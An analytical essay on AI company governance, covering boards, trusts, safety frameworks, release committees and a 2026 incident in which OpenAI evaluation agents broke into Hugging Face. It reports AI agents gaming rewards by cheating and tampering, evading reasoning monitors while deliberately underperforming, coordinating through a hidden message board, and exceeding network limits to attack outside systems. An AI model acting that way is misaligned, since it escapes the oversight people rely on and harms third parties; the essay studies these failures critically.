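Most critics expect guardians to do too little, because the company depends on its investors, partners, founders and staff. Fried and Reiter accept this but warn that guardians could also do too much. A mission such as benefiting humanity can't be measured the way profit can, so nobody can reward guardians for pursuing it well. If investors can't replace them either, little stops them from making a serious mistake that could both harm investors and set back the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

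Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought it in 2000 and agreed to let it keep its own board. The independent directors who controlled this board chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's integrity and its "social mission". Unilever kept control of operations and finance. For about twenty years, the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

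In July 2021, the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Opponents boycotted both companies, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the dispute led to lawsuits in the United States and Israel. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and the company lost more in market value than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022, Unilever permanently gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and Israeli-controlled territories, although the directors had wanted to end those sales.

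This example is vivid but hard to learn from, because other problems also hurt Unilever's share price at the time, including its failed bid in January 2022 for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer healthcare business. Fried also discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes his paper covers.

The directors failed partly because they had too little power. They could announce the end of a contract, but Unilever ran the business and found a way around them. OpenAI's directors were in a similar position in 2023. Fried and Reiter count the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman as the second case of double trouble, since he got his job back and the researchers who cared most about safety eventually left, some to start potential competitors. Both boards could challenge people they depended on but could not win. These cases could suggest that guardians need less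 power, or that they need more control over the operations that matter.

Two failures among three companies is a poor record, although three companies are too few to support a general rule. Fried and Reiter looked for other companies with the same built-in conflict and found none. Foundations or trusts control the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, for example, but their missions fit well with making a profit. The guardians at Ben & Jerry's went two decades without a public crisis, several times longer than the LTBT has existed.

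### The risk of doing too little

Critics who think AI could be catastrophic object to stockholders having an override at all. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust on terms Anthropic had not disclosed, and that the company had not shown that trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. If stockholders do have that power, the trust might make only decisions they would accept anyway.

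The designers defended allowing a supermajority of shareholders to overrule the trust. Amazon and Google, then Anthropic's largest corporate backers, held no voting shares and so could not contribute to that supermajority. The threshold would also rise, making the trust harder for the other shareholders to overrule, which the designers thought appropriate because Anthropic's technology would become more powerful too. They called the trust "a kind of modest experiment", and an experiment needs some way to be corrected if it goes wrong.

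This is a reasonable defence of having an override but not of keeping its terms secret. A trustee considering an unpopular decision has to guess how many stockholders would resist, and so does an outsider judging whether the trustees are free to act. A threshold of 85% would protect the trustees much better than one of 55%, and critics could not tell which was closer to the actual figure.

A temporary majority can also do more than the critique suggests. Stockholders or staff who want to overrule the trust have to organise, gather votes and explain themselves, and in the meantime the trust's directors could delay a release, order an investigation or dismiss an executive. Publicly trying to abolish a safety body during a dispute about safety might also embarrass the company more than accepting the body's decision would. The trust would lose these advantages if an override took effect within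 hours, which a company with a few thousand employees could probably arrange.

The trust also faces financial pressure. At the time of the listing, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. The Tech Portal also reports that six technology companies, including the chip makers Nvidia and AMD and Google's parent company Alphabet, bought $26 billion of its shares privately. The company could afford a pause of a few months if its directors ordered one, but during a long pause it would be paying for data centres it was not using to earn money.

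Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic's kill switch a fair bargain for investors because it reduces the chance that guardians do too much, though they acknowledge that it also makes doing too little more likely. They do not expect even strong guardians at one or two companies to help society much, because competitors without such guardians would quickly take any profitable opportunity the guardians refused.

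### Companies without a trust

The trust's four directors could dismiss Amodei as chief executive. Four of the other co-founders could use the Class F share to deny him re-election to the board, but they would need at least one of the trust's directors to remove him as chief executive. Most heads of the other large AI developers answer to fewer people, or only to an owner.

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders secured an ethics board as part of the deal, but Google never published its membership. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that one of their ideas was a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. The founders had little to bargain with, since they had already sold the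 laboratory and relied on Google to pay for its staff and computers. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, created their trust while they still controlled the company.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Pichai can overrule him, and Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can replace the board if they agree. Alphabet's filings up to 2025 show that together they held just over half the votes, mainly through shares with ten votes each. If they disagreed, other shareholders could decide the outcome.

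In March 2019, Google also announced an outside council of eight experts to advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technologies. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. The council could only have given advice, and Google needed nobody's permission to abolish it. Ending Anthropic's trust would at least require a vote or the trust's consent.

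At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chair of the board. He owns roughly an eighth of the company but has about 60% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Directors could in theory dismiss him, but he could replace them at the next election. Meta's Oversight Board, a separate body that reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, has no say over which AI models the company trains. Other shareholders can raise an issue but cannot force a change. The Straits Times reports that Meta for years resisted activists who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, before it agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about it.

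Elon Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Anthropic's. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped that status by May 2024, and no trust or foundation was in a position to object. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public that June. Musk had long held a large majority of SpaceX's votes, and he kept control after the listing. If he decided to release a model against the advice of every director and safety researcher at the company, only a court or a government could stop him.

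## Safety frameworks and the committees that approve releases

Boards and trusts choose who runs an AI company, but they seldom examine individual models. Staff and executives do that under a safety framework, the company's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. OpenAI's framework is the easiest to compare with practice, because the company published several accounts of how it assessed GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released the model in September 2026 after giving it the framework's highest danger rating.

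### How OpenAI assessed Astra

In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks three capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it could create a new kind of threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

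OpenAI starts an assessment with automated tests. Staff choose in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold, and they test a version that almost never refuses a request. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of company leaders from several departments. The SAG can decide whether the model has reached the threshold or ask for deeper research, such as testing by outside experts.

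On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the results that decided the rating. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer.

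Someone still had to interpret these results. One way to reach the threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, and people could disagree about how many systems are "many". OpenAI chose the stricter rating. A reputation for dangerous capability can attract customers, but the rating also obliged the company to add safeguards and delay parts of its work, and it disclosed its suspicion within a day.

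Next, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause such harm. A criminal might use the model, or the model might attack something without permission. In tests where people tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

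OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of misbehaviour. When testers told it to underperform deliberately, the monitors did not detect this. OpenAI still released Astra, partly because it was less likely than Sol to break security restrictions.

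The SAG judges whether such safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework doesn't define that phrase numerically. In those tests, about one in twelve forbidden requests got past Astra's own refusals, although other filters might have caught them. A reasonable committee could have found that rate acceptable or unacceptable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, said it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" even for High models.

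### An adviser that cannot block

The SAG only makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, who decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Under the framework, the SAG should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster".

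Under OpenAI's safety framework, a dangerous model stays unreleased until its safeguards are good enough. This rule can force staff to produce evidence, but the chief executive decides whether the evidence suffices. The rule therefore restrains him only if he accepts the judgement of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or would find it awkward to reject. Rejecting it might well be awkward, because OpenAI promises to record the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information.

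In November 2026, OpenAI described a newer process that requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Read literally, this is weaker than the 2025 framework, which makes the SAG responsible for reviewing every covered release, but it could be loose drafting in a blog post.

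One much firmer instruction in the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with Critical capabilities until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, still described the update as a plan, although the company already suspected that Astra had reached that level. The post of 1 September then set out what safeguards for a Critical model had to cover and announced that Astra's were sufficient.

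OpenAI could reply that a model it merely suspected of being Critical did not trigger the rule, or that its August controls amounted to the missing standard. The first defence is weaker, because the framework also requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI expects to reach the threshold. Even so, the company seems to have both written the standard and judged that Astra met it within about four weeks, whereas an outside examiner would normally want the standard fixed before assessing the model.

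### The Safety and Security Committee

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision to release a model. The SSC can also stop a release by itself. Under conditions that the Delaware Department of Justice obtained in October 2025, the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". This is important because a model might score below High in every tracked area and still deceive its users. The SSC could stop its release without having to show that anyone had broken the framework.

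The conditions also let the committee oversee how OpenAI develops models, and "measures" could include changes to a training run. But halting a release is the only drastic step the conditions mention. Executives could hardly dispute an order not to release a model, but they might dispute the committee's authority to order researchers to stop training one.

Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired the SSC since September 2024. Under the Delaware conditions, the chair must be a director of the Foundation and "will not be a member of the PBC Board", which is the company's board. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) listed the other original members as Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Soon after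 the 2025 restructuring, SecurityWeek reported that the other three members sat on the company's board.

Kolter told SecurityWeek that the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He described these as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". The committee's written powers let it require delays, so "request" may just be polite phrasing, or the committee may usually get delays by asking because it could order them.

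The SSC depends on briefings from executives, but it can also demand reports from leadership under the *Preparedness Framework*, and in 2024 OpenAI promised it regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. Its members still have to know what to ask for, and a technical specialist is more likely to notice that a report omits an important test. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only member known mainly for work on AI.

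That month, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. He is an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI and was among the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. Explaining his decision in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI within a year and 15% within three years, though he stressed that these figures were subjective. He did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

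Christiano can probably read a safety report as critically as the people who wrote it, so executives will find it harder to reassure the committee with a confident summary. His public statement also makes it awkward for him to quietly approve a release he thinks is reckless. But he has only one vote, and if the four earlier members all stayed and the committee decides by majority, he and Kolter would need the support of at least one colleague with a seat on the company's board to halt a release. Christiano asks outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but they cannot judge the committee's proceedings that way because those are confidential.

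### Who decided on Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's posts about Astra use "we" for the Critical rating, the judgement that the safeguards were adequate and the release, and do not name a person or committee that made these decisions. Two executives responsible for safety, Amelia Glaese and Saachi Jain, spoke for the company around the time of the rating, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. The framework implies that the SAG made a recommendation and that Altman or someone he designated approved it. The public record does not show whether that happened, what the SAG recommended, or whether the SSC reviewed the release. In 2024, OpenAI stated that the SSC had reviewed the safety results for its o1 model.

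Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the limits of its task and describing its work accurately to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A model that is very careful about its limits may also give up too easily on difficult tasks, and GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less readily than earlier models. CBS News attributes the decision to the company and mentions no committee.

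OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished model is strong evidence that safety findings can stop a release there, but much weaker evidence of the committees' influence. The SSC might have ordered the company to hold the model back, or the SAG might have recommended it and management agreed. Executives might equally have decided alone, since another incident so soon after the Hugging Face break-in would have been very damaging. Christiano had joined 19 days before the decision became public, but nothing published connects him to it.

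OpenAI continued to release dangerous models when it thought it could control who used them. In November, it gave GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. The model had helped build working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The *Preparedness Framework* accepts restricted access as a safeguard, so a Critical rating does not rule out release. OpenAI must then decide which customers to trust, and again it has not said who made that decision.

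No committee at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind is publicly known to have overruled management on a release. Kolter declined to tell SecurityWeek whether the SSC had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. A committee may influence decisions without using its veto, since executives can drop a plan they expect it to reject.

Secrecy has a purpose, since staff may speak more freely if their doubts will not appear in the press, and a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. But OpenAI could publish, some months after each release, what the SAG recommended and whether the SSC asked for changes, without describing any vulnerabilities. Until a company does something like this, outsiders cannot tell whether its committees are effective.

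### A test that bypassed a safety board

A committee can't use its veto if a company acts before getting its approval. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve powerful models before either company released them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the *New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used the model, then confirmed that it had and said the board had approved the tests afterwards.

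OpenAI's directors learned of the breach from an employee, not from management. Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that the employee stopped one of the directors after a long board meeting and asked whether the board knew about it. Altman had not mentioned it during the meeting. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork, she found that the joint board had approved only one.

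These reports rely largely on people who had fallen out with Altman or left the company, though Microsoft's confirmation supports the central claim. The test was small and apparently did little damage, but it shows how a required approval can fail when the people who need it control the launch. Microsoft had helped set up the safety board, yet its engineers could put the model online without the board's approval. Approval was also easier to get afterward, because refusing it would have meant declaring that one of the board's two sponsors had acted unsafely.

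A technical lock would have prevented this more reliably than a stricter charter. If a model could not run outside the research systems until the safety board had issued a key, Microsoft would have had to ask the board first. Toner's request for documents took less effort, but it worked only because she doubted what she had heard.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's. The main difference is who decides. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer together determined whether a model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were sufficient. If they decided to release it, they had to share the reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust first.

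A responsible scaling officer has more power than the SAG because he takes part in the decision. He is also supposed to interpret the policy, handle employees' reports that the company has broken it, and tell the board about serious breaches. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the study of twelve companies' policies by the nonprofit SaferAI, found that only Anthropic described such an executive in detail.

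Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, is a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. If banks are any guide, his rank and involvement count in his favour, but it is harder to call him independent. As chief science officer he helps to lead the research whose results he judges, and he is one of the seven founders who control half the votes on general matters. His wealth and standing might make him freer than an ordinary employee to contradict Dario Amodei, the chief executive, but they also give him a very large stake in the company's success.

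Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. The 2025 policy required executives to inform the board before a release but not to get its consent. The directors could still have intervened, because a board can overrule any executive, but only between receiving the reports and the launch. A committee that meets every few weeks could easily miss that interval.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels" much as OpenAI uses its thresholds. The February 2025 version assigned the approval of safety plans to "appropriate" governance bodies and gave three internal councils as examples, one for advanced AI, one for responsibility more generally, and one that covered all of Google. In the September 2025 revision, Google DeepMind (2025) promised to determine explicitly whether a model's risks were acceptable. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked capability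 levels" in some areas.

An outsider can't tell which of Google's three councils must agree, or what happens if two of them disagree. All three are part of the company, and their members ultimately answer to executives who can overrule them. Google may have clear internal rules on these points, and if so, it could easily publish them.

### Who can change the rules

A committee applies whatever framework is in force, so the power to amend that framework may matter more than a vote on any single release. In 2024, OpenAI planned for its Safety and Security Committee to approve its new safety framework. Under the version published in April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group instead makes a recommendation on proposed changes, and leadership decides. The board could reverse an amendment, as it could any management decision, but it would have to take the initiative.

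Anthropic's 2025 policy was stricter. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer could propose changes, but the board had to approve them after consulting the trust. Even with this requirement, Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. The standard no longer required the company to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, including many employees with access to systems that handle the model's parameters. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out that the company had weakened the standard just before it needed to meet it. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, since insider theft is very hard to prevent, but that would also have been true a year earlier.

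A company can also get round a rule by interpreting it narrowly. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and with it California's AI safety law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. One line of the framework requires a safeguards report on misalignment, the risk of a model acting against its developers' intentions, whenever a model is High in any tracked area. But the line appears in a table entry about long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long operations without human direction. OpenAI maintained that it had complied because it read the line as applying only to models that also have that ability.

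Both readings are defensible, but OpenAI wrote the rule, decided what it meant and concluded that it had followed it. A court or regulator might eventually choose between the readings, but by then the model would have been in use for months.

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It removed that pledge in February 2026, in the most contentious amendment to a safety framework so far. TIME reported that month that under the new version, Anthropic would delay development only if it led its competitors and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

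Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone if it stopped training models while its rivals raced ahead. The company also argued that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace and those that paused would lose their ability to do useful safety research. It replaced the pledge with commitments to report regularly to the public on risk and to publish a plan for its safety work. Amodei's later proposal that the whole industry slow down fits this position.

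Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had read a draft of the policy. He approved of the greater openness but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and never crosses a threshold that would raise an alarm. The old pledge had such a threshold, and it was easier to check because the new one depends on whether Anthropic is ahead and by how much. Executives will make that estimate, and in a close race they can nearly always conclude that they have no lead to spare.

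Anthropic's argument is reasonable, since one company's pause might change little if three others carried on. But that was equally true in 2023, when the company made the promise partly in the hope that others would copy it. By withdrawing the promise when it might soon have become hard to keep, Anthropic signaled to competitors that such promises last only while they are easy to keep.

OpenAI has a similar but narrower clause. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind likewise warned in 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. A sensible argument for this flexibility is that restricting access to a model prevents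 little harm if anyone can download an equally capable one that explains how to make a weapon.

The clause makes the worst behaviour in the industry everyone's reference point. Suppose we scored safeguards out of ten, and a careful company got nine while its most careless rival got three. The clause would let the careful company fall to four, which is still "more protective" than the rival, and other companies with a similar clause could follow. The condition about overall risk does little to prevent this, because each extra model looks less significant as the world becomes more dangerous. OpenAI's requirement to announce any change is more useful, since it would at least give critics and legislators something specific to challenge.

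### What twelve frameworks promise

SaferAI found that such flexibility is common when it assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. SaferAI scored the frameworks before Anthropic removed its pause pledge.

The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve.

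| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions, who may challenge them and who audits them. The researchers suggest this may be because companies can copy governance from older industries, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks of AI. If so, the low scores are hard to excuse, because a company can appoint a risk officer without any new research. The median score for having one was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail.

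Much of the wording in these frameworks leaves companies free to do as they like. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Some commitments also became weaker between versions without clear justification. The researchers accept that flexibility may be practical when the technology is so uncertain, but conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

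The study scores companies' documents rather than their conduct. The researchers looked more for the presence of commitments than for their quality, and had to use their own judgement in scoring them. The benchmark is also demanding because it comes from industries with decades of accidents and regulation. A low score therefore does not show that a company is careless, but it does mean that someone who had read OpenAI's framework closely would have had little basis for predicting that the company would release Astra and then hold back its successor.

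## Decisions researchers make before a release review

OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in July 2026, so no release review would have stopped it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model as an internal research prototype, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, that only a small number of staff used.

METR had described this gap in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which pointed out that testing a model before release does not catch misbehaviour during training or internal use. Governments require laboratories that study dangerous pathogens to take precautions long before anything leaves the building, and METR wanted similar rules for AI developers.

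Even when a model is meant for release, reviewers see it after research teams have made many of the choices that shaped it. OpenAI's investigators found that one training run behind the prototype had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating or tampering with their surroundings, and that tampering became more common as the run went on. Presumably nobody had decided to reward cheating. Researchers had set a very large number of tasks, some of which did not work as intended, and the scoring could count a stolen answer as correct.

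A release review still matters, because far more people use a released model than an unreleased one. But a strict review may create risks, because committees want evidence of the worst a model can do, and researchers have to run dangerous tests to get it. The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in was a test of this kind.

### What limits a researcher

Most limits on what researchers can run exist for reasons other than safety. Computing budgets, for example, are meant to control costs. A large training run needs so many chips that a senior person has to approve it. An evaluation usually needs far fewer, but the cost of a run is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

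Access permissions determine which models, data and networks a researcher can use, and what an agent can reach while working for the researcher. Before the incident, OpenAI set different network restrictions for different work because some tasks needed web pages or software packages. This was reasonable, but it meant that people made decisions about containment whenever they configured an experiment.

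In code review, a colleague reads a change to a program before it takes effect. The colleague mainly checks that the code does what its author intended, and this check doesn't catch unwise intentions.

Some runs also need approval before they start. This suits a big training run that a company has planned for months, but it works less well for evaluations, which are frequent and repetitive. A manager who approved an evaluation last month will probably approve it again for a new model, even though the new model may make the same test much more dangerous.

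Of these limits, only monitoring can detect something unexpected after the work has begun. It works only if someone sees the right information and has the authority to stop the run.

### The evaluation that reached Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measured whether a model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI has not publicly named a person or committee that approved it. In its technical report, the company calls the work "routine testing", which suggests that nobody thought it needed special permission.

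OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test with 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. The researchers let some agents reason for much longer than OpenAI's commercial products allow. They also left out the standing instructions and other protections that customers' versions have. In a later experiment, adding those instructions and the software around them made a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. Each choice made sense in a test of maximum ability, but together they gave persistent agents problems they might not be able to solve and little reason to stop trying.

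OpenAI already monitored written reasoning in many of its most advanced training runs and most internal coding, but not in these evaluations, so staff had to work out what the agents were doing from network alerts and a server failure.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
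| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken control of an internal software service. They rebuilt it, and cyber evaluations resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible |
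| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly |

OpenAI found out about the break-in nine days after it began and nearly eight weeks after its own staff first saw forbidden internet access. It told the public within about a day of finding out. Hugging Face had already caught and contained the intrusion itself and reported it to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network. If the agents had left that network alone, OpenAI might have learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

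Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the outage eight days later did not know about it. They saw a compromised service and repaired it, which wiped the messages as a side effect. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI acknowledges that it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem. A security team naturally looks for the vulnerability and closes it, but someone who studied model behaviour might have asked why the agents were looking for vulnerabilities and whether they would look for another.

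The advice of 27 June is harder to judge because, as Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the technical report includes none of the employees' reasoning. The on-call staff may have thought the activity harmless because the agents were supposed to be hacking something. They may also have hesitated to interrupt another team's work. These explanations call for different remedies, and outsiders cannot tell which applies. When California sued OpenAI in November, its attorney general alleged a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is a plaintiff's claim about the company as a whole and not evidence about this decision.

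OpenAI concedes in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report it published the same day, it wrote "could" instead of "should". OpenAI also reports that its safety committees reviewed the investigation and the repairs, but its account of the decisions in June and early July does not mention the committees.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

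Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unnamed internal model broke into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

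Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement and about three months after the earliest case. The timing suggests OpenAI's trouble prompted Anthropic to look, or at least to look harder.

A second person checking the configuration might have caught Anthropic's mistake. A second check would have helped less at OpenAI, which had tested its isolated environment and believed it worked. But at both companies, a routine test harmed outsiders before anyone in charge understood what was happening. Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's foundation seems to have affected how a research team set up an evaluation.

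### Stopping and restarting

OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs soon after the July alert, but stopping the model itself took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the prototype's family of models. On 29 July, they shut down another version that they had since identified, which shows that a company can fully stop a model only if it knows everywhere the model is running.

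During its two-week pause in reinforcement learning, OpenAI tested its security and moved staff to safety work. Sam Altman gave a broader reason than the break-in. He told the journalist Alex Heath, in a remark Mowshowitz quotes, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

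Both companies accepted losses to make these pauses, which is good evidence that they will interrupt research after a serious incident. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when it had done enough to resume. OpenAI later agreed to let METR assess its largest reinforcement learning run, though assessing the run does not give METR the power to keep it on hold.

Smaller pauses also affect employees. OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model from internal use for more testing. One employee, quoted by Mowshowitz, called it a "well loved system" and said its removal slowed the company's own work. When reviewers withdraw a model from internal use, they often take a useful tool away from their colleagues or themselves. OpenAI says that when the model returned, it added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. That user may be best placed to recognise a problem, but is also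 waiting for the task to finish.

### Reviews between stages and safety cases

OpenAI now requires a safety review before internal deployment, so employees can no longer start using a model widely as soon as it is ready. This addresses the gap that METR described. The review might not have prevented the July incident, which happened during research, before internal deployment.

OpenAI wants to use safety cases for the training stage itself. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Older safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, including inside the company.

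A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this training run cannot harm anyone outside the company". Its authors divide that into smaller claims, perhaps that the agents cannot reach the internet and that staff would notice and stop them if they did. They provide evidence for each claim. A reviewer can reject one poorly supported claim without arguing that the whole project is dangerous.

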